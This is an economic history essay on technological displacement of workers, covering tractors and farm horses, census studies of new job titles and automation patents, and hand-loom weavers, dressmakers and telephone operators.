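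Counting the farms that had tractors makes the change look slower than it was, because large farms bought them first. By 1940 tractors supplied about 65 percent of the pulling power on American farms. Many farms with neither horses nor tractors probably hired a neighbor who had a tractor, and this work became a source of income for tractor owners. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for other farmers.

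Cheap horses also slowed the change. Breeders could not quickly reduce the number of animals, so when demand fell, prices fell instead. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse costs $20 a year to replace and $80 to feed, and that a tractor doing the work of four horses costs $380 a year. Four horses cost $400, so the tractor is cheaper. As more farmers buy tractors, the cost of replacing a horse falls to $10 a year and the cost of feed to $60. Four horses now cost $280, so the next farmer has good reason to keep them, even though the tractor works as well as before. Olmstead and Rhode think this is why so many studies found little difference in cost between the two.

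Falling horse prices also help explain why the South was slow to adopt tractors. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor. Horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

Breeders reacted faster than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10 percent drop in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of raising one, cut the ratio of colts to all horses by about 7 to 9 percent. In six breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks in the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. With few young animals arriving, the average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935,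 much as the teamsters' trade had aged.

### How much labor tractors saved

The USDA estimated that, compared with the years around 1920, tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care a year by 1944. The tractor's share of the savings after 1944 is harder to separate out, because combines, cotton pickers and hay balers spread at the same time and worked best with tractors. Olmstead and Rhode credited tractors with three-quarters of the hours saved before the harvest and none of those saved during it. Including animal care, this added 1.74 billion hours to the yearly saving by 1959.

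The total of 3.44 billion hours equals the work of about 1.7 million people at 2,000 hours a year each. That number of workers is 27 percent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960, and nearly three times the 623,000 jobs that McKinsey says the car destroyed.

The estimate is best read as hours of work saved rather than jobs lost, since it does not track whether workers left the farm. Farm workers typically worked fewer than 2,000 hours a year, which would make the number of workers higher, perhaps two million. But nearly two-fifths of the saving came from animal care, which farm families did in small pieces every day. A farmer who no longer had to feed horses may just have had a shorter day.

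Tractors created some new farm tasks, but not nearly enough to replace the old ones. Between 1944 and 1960, the time farmers spent each year on horse care fell by 683 million hours, while the time they spent repairing and maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by about 100 million.

More of the new work was in factories. By 1939 tractor making employed more wage earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry. Established farm equipment makers did much better than the carriage makers had. They raised their share of wheeled tractor sales from 26 percent in 1921 to 96 percent in 1929, and Ford was the only car maker to succeed in the business. Olmstead and Rhode infer that it was easier for equipment firms to learn to build engines than for car firms to learn what farmers needed.

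Tractors also made farms larger. In a study of North and South Dakota, 44 percent of farmers who bought a tractor took on more land, an average of 139 acres each. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms encouraged farmers to buy tractors and that tractors led to larger farms. They calculate that without tractors there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. This estimate assumes that the workers saved by tractors would have been spread across farms at the 1960 average of 1.8 per farm, so it depends on the same conversion from hours to people.

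### Did the loss of feed demand cause the farm slump?

Farm prices collapsed in 1920, and Cavert thought the shrinking demand for horse feed was a bigger cause of the slump than most people realized. Olmstead and Rhode say that tractors "almost surely" depressed prices by freeing land. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, partly because many other things changed at the same time. The index numbers below come from Zobbe and Paarlberg (2003), *The Shaky Foundation of Farm Policy in the United States*, and use the average for 1909 to 1914 as 100. The last column compares the prices farmers received with the prices they paid.

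| Year | Prices farmers received | Value of farm exports | Farm prices relative to prices paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 101 | 127 | 101 |
| 1919 | 213 | 333 | 105 |
| 1920 | 211 | 225 | 105 |
| 1921 | 125 | 166 | 82 |
| 1925 | 156 | 164 | 99 |
| 1929 | 146 | 129 | 95 |
| 1932 | 65 | 51 | 61 |

The end of the wartime export boom explains the crash of 1920 and 1921, when farm prices fell by 41 percent in a year, much better than the decline in horses does. European farms recovered, the general price level fell, and railroad freight rates rose by more than a third. *Agricultural Crises and Government Responses Between the World Wars* describes the same sequence in other countries outside the combat zones, where farmers prospered during the war and struggled after it. The decline in horses was too small to explain the crash. Cavert's figures show about 600,000 fewer horses and mules on farms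 in 1921 than in 1920. At three acres of feed per animal, this freed 1.8 million acres, or half a percent of the country's cropland.

The loss of feed demand had more time to have an effect later in the 1920s, but by then farm prices had partly recovered. Federico compared five measures of American farm prices relative to other prices, and four were back to about their prewar level by 1929. The exception was the measure that compares farm prices with prices across the whole economy, which also puts hay's fall in context. Federico sees farmers' debts from the boom as the real weakness. Land prices had risen 70 percent between 1913 and 1920, and farmers who had borrowed when prices peaked had to repay out of much smaller incomes.

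Economists at the time disagreed about the cause of the slump. Zobbe and Paarlberg describe one school, led by John D. Black of Harvard, which thought farmers tended to produce too much, and another, led by George Warren of Cornell, which blamed unstable money. Zobbe and Paarlberg find more support for Warren. Warren and a colleague had also published one of the estimates Cavert used, that the loss of horses released 18 million acres. An economist could believe that the loss of horses had released a great deal of land and still think the slump had a different main cause.

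The recovery in prices does not rule out an effect, because they might have recovered further if horses had still been eating their share. If the released land had raised farm output by 8 percent, and each 1 percent price cut sold only half a percent more food, prices would have had to fall by about 16 percent to sell it all. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because some land went out of use. The Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station reported that farmland in Missouri, a leading horse-breeding state, shrank from 34.8 million to 32.6 million acres. It pointed out that farming less land also reduced the need for work animals, so the slump was a cause of the horses' decline as well as a possible effect.

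On this evidence, the loss of the feed market gradually lowered prices, especially for hay and oats, and made it harder for farmers in debt to recover. Each farmer who bought a tractor may have been better off, but farmers as a group had more to sell and received lower prices.

The second collapse in farm prices, after 1929, also happened too fast for the decline in horses to have caused it, but it did hurt the car industry. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland found in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early US Great Depression* that car sales fell most in crop-growing areas, both across states and across Ohio counties. They argue that falling farm prices, incomes and spending may explain 10 to 30 percent of the drop in national output in 1930.

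### What cars did to local economies

The Ohio comparison measures how farm incomes affected car sales. The effect of cars on local jobs would be more useful for the history of work, but no study seems to have estimated it for the period before the Second World War. In their paper on the 1920s, Eli and colleagues wrote that economists had done almost no work on the car's economic effects in that decade. There also seems to be almost no work on how paved roads affected county employment.

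Eli and colleagues found that in 1929 states had more cars per head where the population was sparser, incomes were higher and more people could read. Over the decade, ownership grew proportionally faster in states that had started with few cars. Alabama went from 2 cars per 100 people to 9, and California from 12 to 31. The researchers present these findings as correlations. Their paper on the Model T also mapped cars by county in California and found a similar shift toward rural areas. Neither the state nor the county data measure changes in jobs.

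Their only employment figures are national. Car making, including bodies and parts, employed 1.8 percent of factory wage earners in 1914 and 5.1 percent in 1929.

It is odd that economists have neglected farmers' cars, because farmers spent more than twice as much on cars as on tractors between 1910 and 1939. Eli and colleagues suggest that tractors are easier to study because they had one purpose, so economists can treat buying one as a question of cost. People bought cars for business, shopping, commuting and pleasure, which makes both their reasons and the results harder to trace.

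Accounts from the time suggest that cars moved some work from villages to larger towns. Cavert reported that Minnesota farm families with cars bought their clothes in towns with more choice, and that many small villages no longer had a doctor. A county that gained a garage could have lost a general store over the same years. Without local employment figures, it is impossible to say which change was larger or how often both happened in the same place.

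### Who lost, and how near the new jobs were

Horse owners and feed growers lost money, but most of them still had farms. Hired hands and tenants were more vulnerable. According to the USDA studies that Olmstead and Rhode read, farmers liked tractors partly because they could get the work done on time without hired help. That meant fewer days of work for farm laborers.

Southern farms adopted tractors late but quickly. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the share of farms with tractors rose from 3.6 percent in 1940 to 47 percent in 1959. Federal money usually helped large landowners rather than small farmers, tenants and sharecroppers, according to a review of *Mule South to Tractor South* in Small Farmer's Journal.

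White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, says that tractors freed millions of workers for the growing manufacturing and service industries. That is plausible as a national total for the years after 1940. During the 1940s, the number of drivers, car mechanics, car-factory operatives and attendants rose by about 700,000. The labor that tractors saved between 1944 and 1959 equaled that of about 870,000 workers. But the workforce grew by more than seven million in the 1940s, and displaced farm workers had to compete with other workers for the 700,000 new jobs.

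The 1930s were much worse. City jobs were scarce, and unemployed workers moved to farm regions instead of away from them. Distance also made it harder to move into car-related work. Garages, filling stations and trucking firms spread across the country, so a laborer in Iowa or Mississippi might find one nearby, but each hired only a few people. The car factories that hired thousands were mostly around Detroit, more than 600 miles from Memphis.

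## Studies of new job titles

Tables of broad occupations miss new work that people do under an old name, such as a farmer's tractor repairs. To measure it, researchers need a detailed list of job titles kept up to date for decades. The best available for the United States is the Census Bureau's index of occupations. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to estimate how many Americans do jobs that earlier editions did not list.

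### How a title gets into the index

Each edition contains about 35,000 job titles, grouped under a few hundred occupations. When census clerks keep seeing a job description that fits none of the titles, they tell their managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. Sommeliers, for example, first got an entry in the 2010 edition, ten years after specialists in artificial intelligence and forty years after mental-health counselors.

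The researchers used software to find titles with no close match in the previous edition, then checked the results by hand. They rejected titles that only reworded an old one, such as "Software applications developer" when "Software developer" was already listed. They kept a title if it seemed to add a specialty, a tool or method, or a required qualification. Many of the titles they kept had little to do with technology, such as "Tattooer" in 1950 and "Drama therapist" in 2018.

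To check whether the index reflects real changes in work, they looked up the titles in Google's collection of digitized books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in books peaked, or in the decade before. This suggests the bureau adds titles as they become common, not when people first use them.

The index doesn't show how many people hold each title, so the researchers estimated it:

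people in new work = people in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

The 1950 census counted 693,000 car mechanics. If the index listed 50 titles for them and five were new (both numbers are invented), the method would count a tenth of the mechanics, or 69,300, as doing new work. This is right if new titles have as many holders as old ones on average. If the five new titles were rare specialties with only 10,000 mechanics in total, the estimate would be almost seven times the true number.

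### How much work is new

With this method, Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

Two years later, the same team counted these workers directly in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026). They used people's descriptions of their own jobs from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from a large Census Bureau survey covering 2011 to 2023. Software matched each description to the closest title in the index. In the recent survey, 18.3 percent of workers had titles added since 1970, compared with about one in three by the older method.

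The 60 percent figure is probably too high. If the older method overstates the share by as much for the whole period since 1940, the true share is closer to a third. That adjustment is crude, because older titles have had longer to fill with workers, and because the direct count treats doubtful matches as old work and so probably undercounts new work. A range from a third to 60 percent is safer than either number.

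The figures for single periods are even less certain. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the data behind *New Frontiers* to calculate how much work was in titles added in the latest period. The table sets these figures beside those from *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin, 2009; journal version 2011), which introduced the method. Each share covers only titles added since the baseline year next to it, so the shares in a column don't add up to a total.

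| Year | Baseline | Esposito and Zhang | Baseline | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930 | 9.7% | – | – |
| 1950 | 1940 | 26.7% | – | – |
| 1980 | – | – | 1965 | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 1980 | 3.8% | 1977 | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 1990 | 11.4% | 1990 | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 2000 | 9.9% | – | – |

The 26.7 percent for 1950 does not mean that a quarter of Americans took up new kinds of work in the 1940s, because the bureau reorganized the index between the two editions, and a method that compares lists can count reorganized titles as new ones. If, for example, the 1940 index had a single entry for garage mechanics and the 1950 index replaced it with separate entries for brakes, ignition, radiators and all other garage work, a man who had been fixing radiators since 1925 would have a new title for the same job. Checking by hand removes some of these cases but not all, since splitting an entry can also reflect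 real specialization.

In the direct count, only 4.9 percent of the workers whom the researchers could trace from 1940 to 1950 had titles added after 1940. For that count, they reclassified as old work the catch-all entries left over from such splits. They also didn't have to assume that every title has the same number of workers, so the gap between 4.9 and 26.7 percent can't all be due to the reorganization.

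The dip in 1990 is also partly due to record keeping. The bureau made few changes to the index that year, so titles that appeared in the 1980s may not have been added until 2000. The 2026 paper therefore combines the 1990 and 2000 editions. The 2018 figure covers 18 years because the bureau barely updated the index in 2010.

Lin's figures differ because their baselines and sources differ. The figures for 1980 and 1990 come from comparing editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalog that describes the duties of each job. The figure for 2000 comes from comparing the 1990 and 2000 census indexes. The share falls by almost half just when the source changes, and Lin warns against reading the three figures as a trend. Even for 2000, when both series use the census index, one gives 4.4 percent and the other 11.4, most likely because the researchers disagreed about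 which entries were new. Lin counted 840 of 30,900 entries as new.

These shares therefore can't show whether new work has been arriving faster or slower. Leaving 1950 aside, the only consistent finding is that several percent of workers at any time have titles that were not in the catalog ten or twenty years earlier.

### Telling automation from augmentation

The researchers also wanted to know which inventions lead to new work. Automation is technology that does a worker's tasks, such as a washing machine that replaces a laundress. Augmentation is technology that adds to what a worker can produce, such as a new nail treatment that a manicurist can sell.

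"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" sorted every US patent for an invention from 1920 to 2018 by comparing its wording with two descriptions of each occupation. One was the Labor Department's account of the tasks workers perform. The other was the list of job titles in the census index, which gives an idea of what the occupation produces. A patent that resembled the tasks counted as automation, and one that resembled the titles counted as augmentation.

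The comparison uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists. "Research" and "quantify", for example, have similar lists despite their different spellings. The researchers averaged the lists for all the nouns and verbs in each document, giving more weight to distinctive words, and used the averages to measure how close each patent was to each occupation. They kept the closest 15 percent of pairs in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

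A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers because such coats need less ironing. A patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails counted as augmentation for the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. A method for securing data counted as both, as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for office machine operators. Similarly, an improved truck engine in 1915 would have been automation for teamsters, by taking over hauling, and augmentation for mechanics, by giving them something new to repair.

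Occupations with many automation patents also tended to have many augmentation patents, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The researchers could separate them because some occupations had far more of one kind than the other. From 1940 to 1980, elevator operators, typesetters and telegraph operators had mostly automation patents, while shipping clerks, buyers and civil engineers had mostly augmentation patents.

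"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" found that an occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference once augmentation was taken into account. Changes in what people buy also mattered. New titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports after 1990, and faster in those that served a growing age group.

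However, job growth might lead to patents, because inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing. To deal with this, the researchers used only the part of later patenting that breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier could predict. The table shows the percentage change in an occupation's employment over a decade when it had 10 percent more patents of each kind.

| Patents and method | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
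|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, simple comparison | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Augmentation, using earlier breakthroughs | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Automation, simple comparison | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Automation, using earlier breakthroughs | −0.28 | −0.51 |

In both comparisons, augmentation added fewer jobs after 1980 than before, and automation removed more. The claim that automation has outpaced augmentation since 1980 is based on this result. The changes are probably too large to be chance in the simple comparison, but they could be chance in the stricter one, because its estimates for 1940 to 1980 are imprecise and the one for automation is not clearly different from zero. The researchers say their measures are too new to support a firm conclusion about acceleration.

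Another weakness of the breakthrough method is that growing demand could cause both inventions and job growth. Demand for car travel, for example, grew for half a century. It could have encouraged breakthroughs in the 1920s and separately led garages to hire more mechanics in the 1940s, which would make it look as if the breakthroughs had created the jobs.

The estimates are too limited to support the MIT News report that technology has replaced more American jobs than it has generated, particularly since 1980. They compare occupations within the same industry, so they can show that typist jobs declined relative to systems analyst jobs in insurance, but not whether insurance or the country as a whole had fewer jobs as a result. They also measure the effect of a given increase in patents, so a national total would depend on how many patents of each kind there were and how many people worked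 in the affected occupations.

### Who got the new work

Between 1940 and 1980, new titles were spread across occupations in much the same way as existing jobs, and a large share were in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Mechanics, repairmen, foremen, typists and bookkeepers were among the occupations that quickly gained both workers and titles. After 1980, mechanics, metalworkers, typists and shipping clerks dropped well down the ranking for new titles. New work shifted to well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid service jobs.

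The shift hurt people without a college education most. When middle-paid new work became scarce, new professional jobs made up for the loss among college graduates, but most of the replacement work for other people was in lower-paid personal and health services. The direct count also shows this change. Among workers with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs fell from more than 40 percent of new work in 1950 to less than 25 percent in 2011 to 2023.

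The car trades fit the earlier pattern. In 1925 a man with no college education could become a mechanic or a car-factory operative, and new titles were still appearing in these sorts of jobs in the 1950s. Whether a displaced worker can take up new work depends on its requirements, which have increasingly included a degree.

### How new work differs from more of the old

Hiring ten more truck drivers creates more of an existing kind of work, but if the trucks then need someone who can repair refrigeration units, that job is new work. The 2026 paper argues that this difference matters because new work requires skills that few people have yet, so it should pay better until others learn them.

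In both periods, younger and better-educated people were more likely to do new work, even within the same detailed occupation. In 2011 to 2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than otherwise similar high school graduates, and in 1950 college graduates were 1.3 points more likely. New work was also more common among city dwellers than country people, and among employees than the self-employed. Lin had found that new work was concentrated in cities that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries.

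New work paid about 1.8 percent more than old work in the recent survey and 1.4 percent more in 1950, among people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county. For new titles that came from new technology, the gap was 3.8 percent in the recent survey and 2.2 percent in 1950. Lin estimated a gap of 30 percent or more for 1990 and 2000, but could observe only each worker's broader occupation, so that estimate also includes pay differences between occupations, such as network analysts and cooks.

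The extra pay seems to fade as a title ages. In the recent survey, titles added between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 percent more than old work, those from 1980 to 2000 paid 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s paid slightly less. All these wages come from the same years, so the newest titles might have started out better paid than older titles did. But the pattern appears in titles linked to technology and in other titles, which fits better with the idea that the extra pay fades as the skills become common.

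People who had done new work tended to do it again. Among workers who could be traced from 1940 to 1950, 19 percent of those with a new title in 1940 had a new title in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. They also earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar workers with no such experience. Some of that difference may reflect ability, since it shrinks to 0.7 percent after accounting for 1940 pay, and what remains could be due to chance.

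The best evidence on what creates new work comes from the Second World War, when the government paid for large factories in some counties but not others. Autor and colleagues compared 1,403 counties and found that those given a plant worth at least $10 million had about 10 percent more employment growth in the 1940s. The share of workers in new titles was 0.35 percentage points higher there in 1950, though it had been no higher in 1940. People already working in those counties in 1940 were also more likely to move into new work.

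The factories mostly added jobs of kinds that already existed. For example, a county might have 10,000 workers without a plant, 7 percent of them with new titles. With a plant, it would have 11,000 workers, 7.35 percent of them with new titles. About 110 of the 1,000 extra jobs would be new work, and the rest would be kinds of jobs that the index already listed. A car plant in 1915 probably added a larger share of new work, because so many of its tasks were new, but it also needed clerks, toolmakers and janitors.

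### What the index misses about the car

The car's largest effect on the kinds of work people did came too early for this method, because the comparison starts with the 1930 index. To code that year's census, clerks must already have had titles for the country's 1.3 million motor-vehicle drivers, car-factory operatives, and filling-station and parking attendants. Anyone who later did one of those jobs under the same title counts as doing old work.

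By 1950 these three groups had grown by more than 1.1 million people. A study that started from a 1900 list of titles would count nearly all of these additional people, and most of those already in the jobs in 1930, as doing new work, while a study that starts from 1930 counts only people whose titles entered the index later. So the 7.2 percent of workers with titles added between 1930 and 1950 can't measure the work the car created, and the 60 percent for 2018 leaves out titles added in the car's first thirty years.

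A new title also doesn't necessarily mean an additional job. Suppose two of a garage's ten mechanics start to specialize in automatic transmissions. If the bureau adds a title for that specialty, two people now do new work, but the garage still employs ten mechanics.

The index does not show which jobs disappeared. The bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles, since a clerk may still come across one, so a title for stable hands could stay on the list long after the last city stable closed. Counting new titles therefore gives a gross figure, with no matching figure for losses. Occupations that gained more titles also tended to gain more workers, both before and after 1980, but the correlation was only moderate, and rising demand for what an occupation produces can increase both titles and workers.

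The delay in recording titles is the most important limit when judging a technology that is still spreading. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of airplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

Because of this delay, a 1915 study of new titles would have found little sign of the garage trade, though the trades that were losing work already had their own titles and categories. Esposito and Zhang argue that statistics with this flaw can overstate displacement for years. The index's last full update was in 2018, so it has no titles for jobs that have appeared since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even the direct count, which uses survey answers up to 2023, can only match them to the 2018 titles.

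## Other displaced trades

New job titles can take decades to reach the index, so it is a poor guide to a displacement still under way. Trades that lost their work to machines long ago make better test cases because their outcomes are on record. The car may have been a lucky case, since it led to several large industries that hired people with little schooling. Four other cases help check this: hand-loom weavers in Britain, and dressmakers, telephone operators and concrete workers in the United States.

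### Hand-loom weavers

In the 1770s British weavers wove cloth on hand looms in their cottages. Merchants supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. When spinning mills began producing cheap cotton yarn in the 1780s, merchants needed far more weavers. Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Mechanical spinning increased demand for hand weavers, much as the railroad increased demand for horses.

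The boom raised weavers' pay. In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building laborer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average about a third more than building laborers, which was 93 percent more than they would have earned at the 1768 ratio.

The first profitable power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute over a working day, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to work it, who cost less than hand weavers. A machine that prepared the yarn in advance also allowed one weaver, with an assistant, to run two looms.

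Allen argues that the weavers' high pay led to earlier use of the power loom. A standard piece of handwoven cloth then cost about 300 pence, including yarn, and a power loom could match that at 33 picks a minute. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a building laborer's wage, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to match it. Looms did not run that fast until around 1820. Northern Ireland's linen industry supports this argument. Wages there were low, and weavers kept working by hand until the 1850s, when the famine had made labor scarcer and more expensive. The weavers' pay rose before the machine came into use and encouraged inventors to replace them, whereas teamsters' pay may have risen because men feared the truck.

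The table gives Allen's figures for the cotton trade, with looms and weavers rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth from power looms | Power looms (thousands) | Hand-loom weavers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2 | 208 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14 | 240 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100 | 227 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109 | 188 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225 | 60 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400 | 10 |

By 1832 power looms made more than half of the cloth, yet the number of hand weavers had fallen by only 5 percent. Their pay had already collapsed in the 1820s. The number of workers alone would not have shown the damage for a decade, because weavers kept working for less and less money. By mid-century a building laborer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

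In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out that hand weavers had few other options, and that the power-loom workers who replaced them were fewer, worse paid and in more dangerous jobs. The cotton cloth industry boomed throughout, but this did hand weavers little good because mill owners wanted different workers on different terms.

The pay series tracks the trade, though, not individual weavers. A weaver who left to become a building laborer in 1822 drops out of the figures, so they may overstate how badly the typical weaver of 1815 fared. They better reflect what happened to the men who stayed.

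### Whether wages in general fell behind

British workers as a whole also seem to have gained little for a long time. Output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent, according to Allen's figures as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). Allen calls this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Wages did catch up, but Acemoglu and Johnson quote other historians who reckon this took longer than an average working life.

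Economists disagree about how large the pause was, partly because they disagree about prices. Charles Feinstein and Gregory Clark each built a price index for the period, and real wages grow faster when measured with Clark's. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared their sources, combined what seemed the best parts of each, and got a result much closer to Feinstein's.

Crafts (2022), *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that the buying power of wages grew more slowly than output, but finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day and earns the value of 6. With a better machine she makes 20 yards and earns the value of 12, so her share is still 60 percent. If the price of cloth has halved relative to bread,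 her 12 yards buy no more bread than the 6 did. On this reading, employers were not taking a larger share of what workers produced.

*When Did Growth Begin?* offers another explanation, that fast population growth pushed wages down. It estimates that productivity grew about 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860, up from 2 percent per decade before 1800. If population growth was the main cause, wages would have lagged even without the power loom.

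So the national average is weak evidence about displacement. Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse in weaving wages "incontrovertible". Weavers' wages fell relative to the pay of building laborers in the same county, so their losses are clear whichever price index a historian prefers.

### Dressmakers and milliners

Before shops sold ready-made dresses, American women had theirs made by dressmakers, who cut the cloth to fit each customer. Milliners also made hats for individual customers. Women owned about 95 percent of these businesses in the later nineteenth century, and most of their employees were women. Cavounidis and colleagues, who studied the trade alongside teamsters, class these women as skilled workers, but not domestic servants, farm laborers or seamstresses. In 1913 an expert milliner earned $10 to $12 a week and a hat trimmer $15 to $25, while a man driving a two-horse wagon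 earned $10 to $17.

Ready-made clothing took over gradually. Inventors had spent decades developing pattern systems that took much of the skill out of cutting a dress, and department stores spread after 1890. Factories began to make women's clothing in large quantities in the early 1900s.

| Year | Dressmakers and milliners | Share of employed women |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 202,871 | 5.28% |
| 1900 | 409,403 | 8.21% |
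| 1910 | 434,791 | 5.24% |
| 1920 | 234,790 | 2.76% |
| 1930 | 149,172 | 1.37% |
| 1940 | 107,560 | 0.83% |

The trade lost 286,000 workers between 1910 and 1930, a decline of 66 percent. The same researchers' recount puts the loss of teamsters over those years at 244,000, or 58 percent.

The trade's workforce also aged before it shrank. The share of employed 25-year-old women who were dressmakers or milliners fell from 8.6 percent in 1900 to 5.0 percent in 1910, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 percent. Young women seem to have started avoiding the trade while it was still adding workers, as young men did with horse driving.

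The share fell less between 1900 and 1910 than these figures show. The number of employed women in them jumps by two-thirds in that decade, and Edwards thought the 1910 census had counted some 631,000 too many women as farm laborers. Taking them out would raise the 1910 share to about 5.7 percent, still well below 8.2 percent. The ageing is probably real as well, but its exact size is doubtful for the same reason.

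No one has consistent earnings figures for these women, and Cavounidis and colleagues did not follow individual dressmakers as they did teamsters. Clothing factories offered other sewing work, but a seamstress who stitched pre-cut pieces did not need the dressmaker's main skill, and a woman who owned a shop would probably have had to give it up to work in a factory. No one knows how many dressmakers moved to factories and how many stopped working.

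### Telephone operators

The best evidence on women displaced from their jobs concerns telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most American telephones, was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators. Turnover ran as high as 40 percent a year, so many more women worked as operators over time than held the job at any one time. Nearly 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

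The dial telephone let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. Operators still handled long-distance calls and inquiries. AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

The switch to dial telephones is a better natural experiment than the car because a smaller city usually changed over all at once, in a few minutes, and neighboring cities often changed at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these changes using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then compares 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had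 not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison allows for different trends in cities of different sizes.

After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. National totals barely show this drop. Including those who ran private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices, the country had about 205,000 operators in 1930 and 194,000 in 1940. But the number of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 operating switchboards for telephone companies fell from about 108,000 to 42,000. The work had shifted to older workers, as dressmaking and teamster work had.

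#### The women already in the job

Most earlier studies followed only men, because most women changed their surname when they married and researchers could not find them in the next census. To follow individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked women's records under both names. This gave them about 27,500 operators. For most of these operators, they also found several working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

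Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators than those elsewhere, a reduction of roughly a third. The operators in dial cities were only 1 point more likely to have a different job at a telephone company, and there was little sign that they had moved to private switchboards.

Women over 25 fared worst. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs they lost. The switch also made operators of any age who were still working about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Some operators, especially older ones, moved away.

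These measures don't capture all of the operators' losses. "Lower-paying" refers to the typical pay in an occupation, not to what a given woman earned. A government survey in the early 1930s traced 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. Telephone companies had taken back 18, and another 33 had found work in shops, offices, factories and other places. The remaining 27, more than a third, had not been taken back or found other work. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

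#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The switch had removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all white American-born women aged 16 to 25, but the share of that group with a job rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the data can't firmly rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work.

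The jobs these women took instead are somewhat reassuring. Among those working, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Other shares have to rise when one falls, so only the distribution of the gains is informative. If the would-be operators had spread across occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points. Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Restaurant work paid less, and it absorbed most of the youngest women.

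Hardly any of these jobs came from the dial telephone itself. The technicians who maintained the new switches were nearly all men. Telephone rates usually went up after the change to dial, and the change saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, so cheaper or better service can't explain the hiring.

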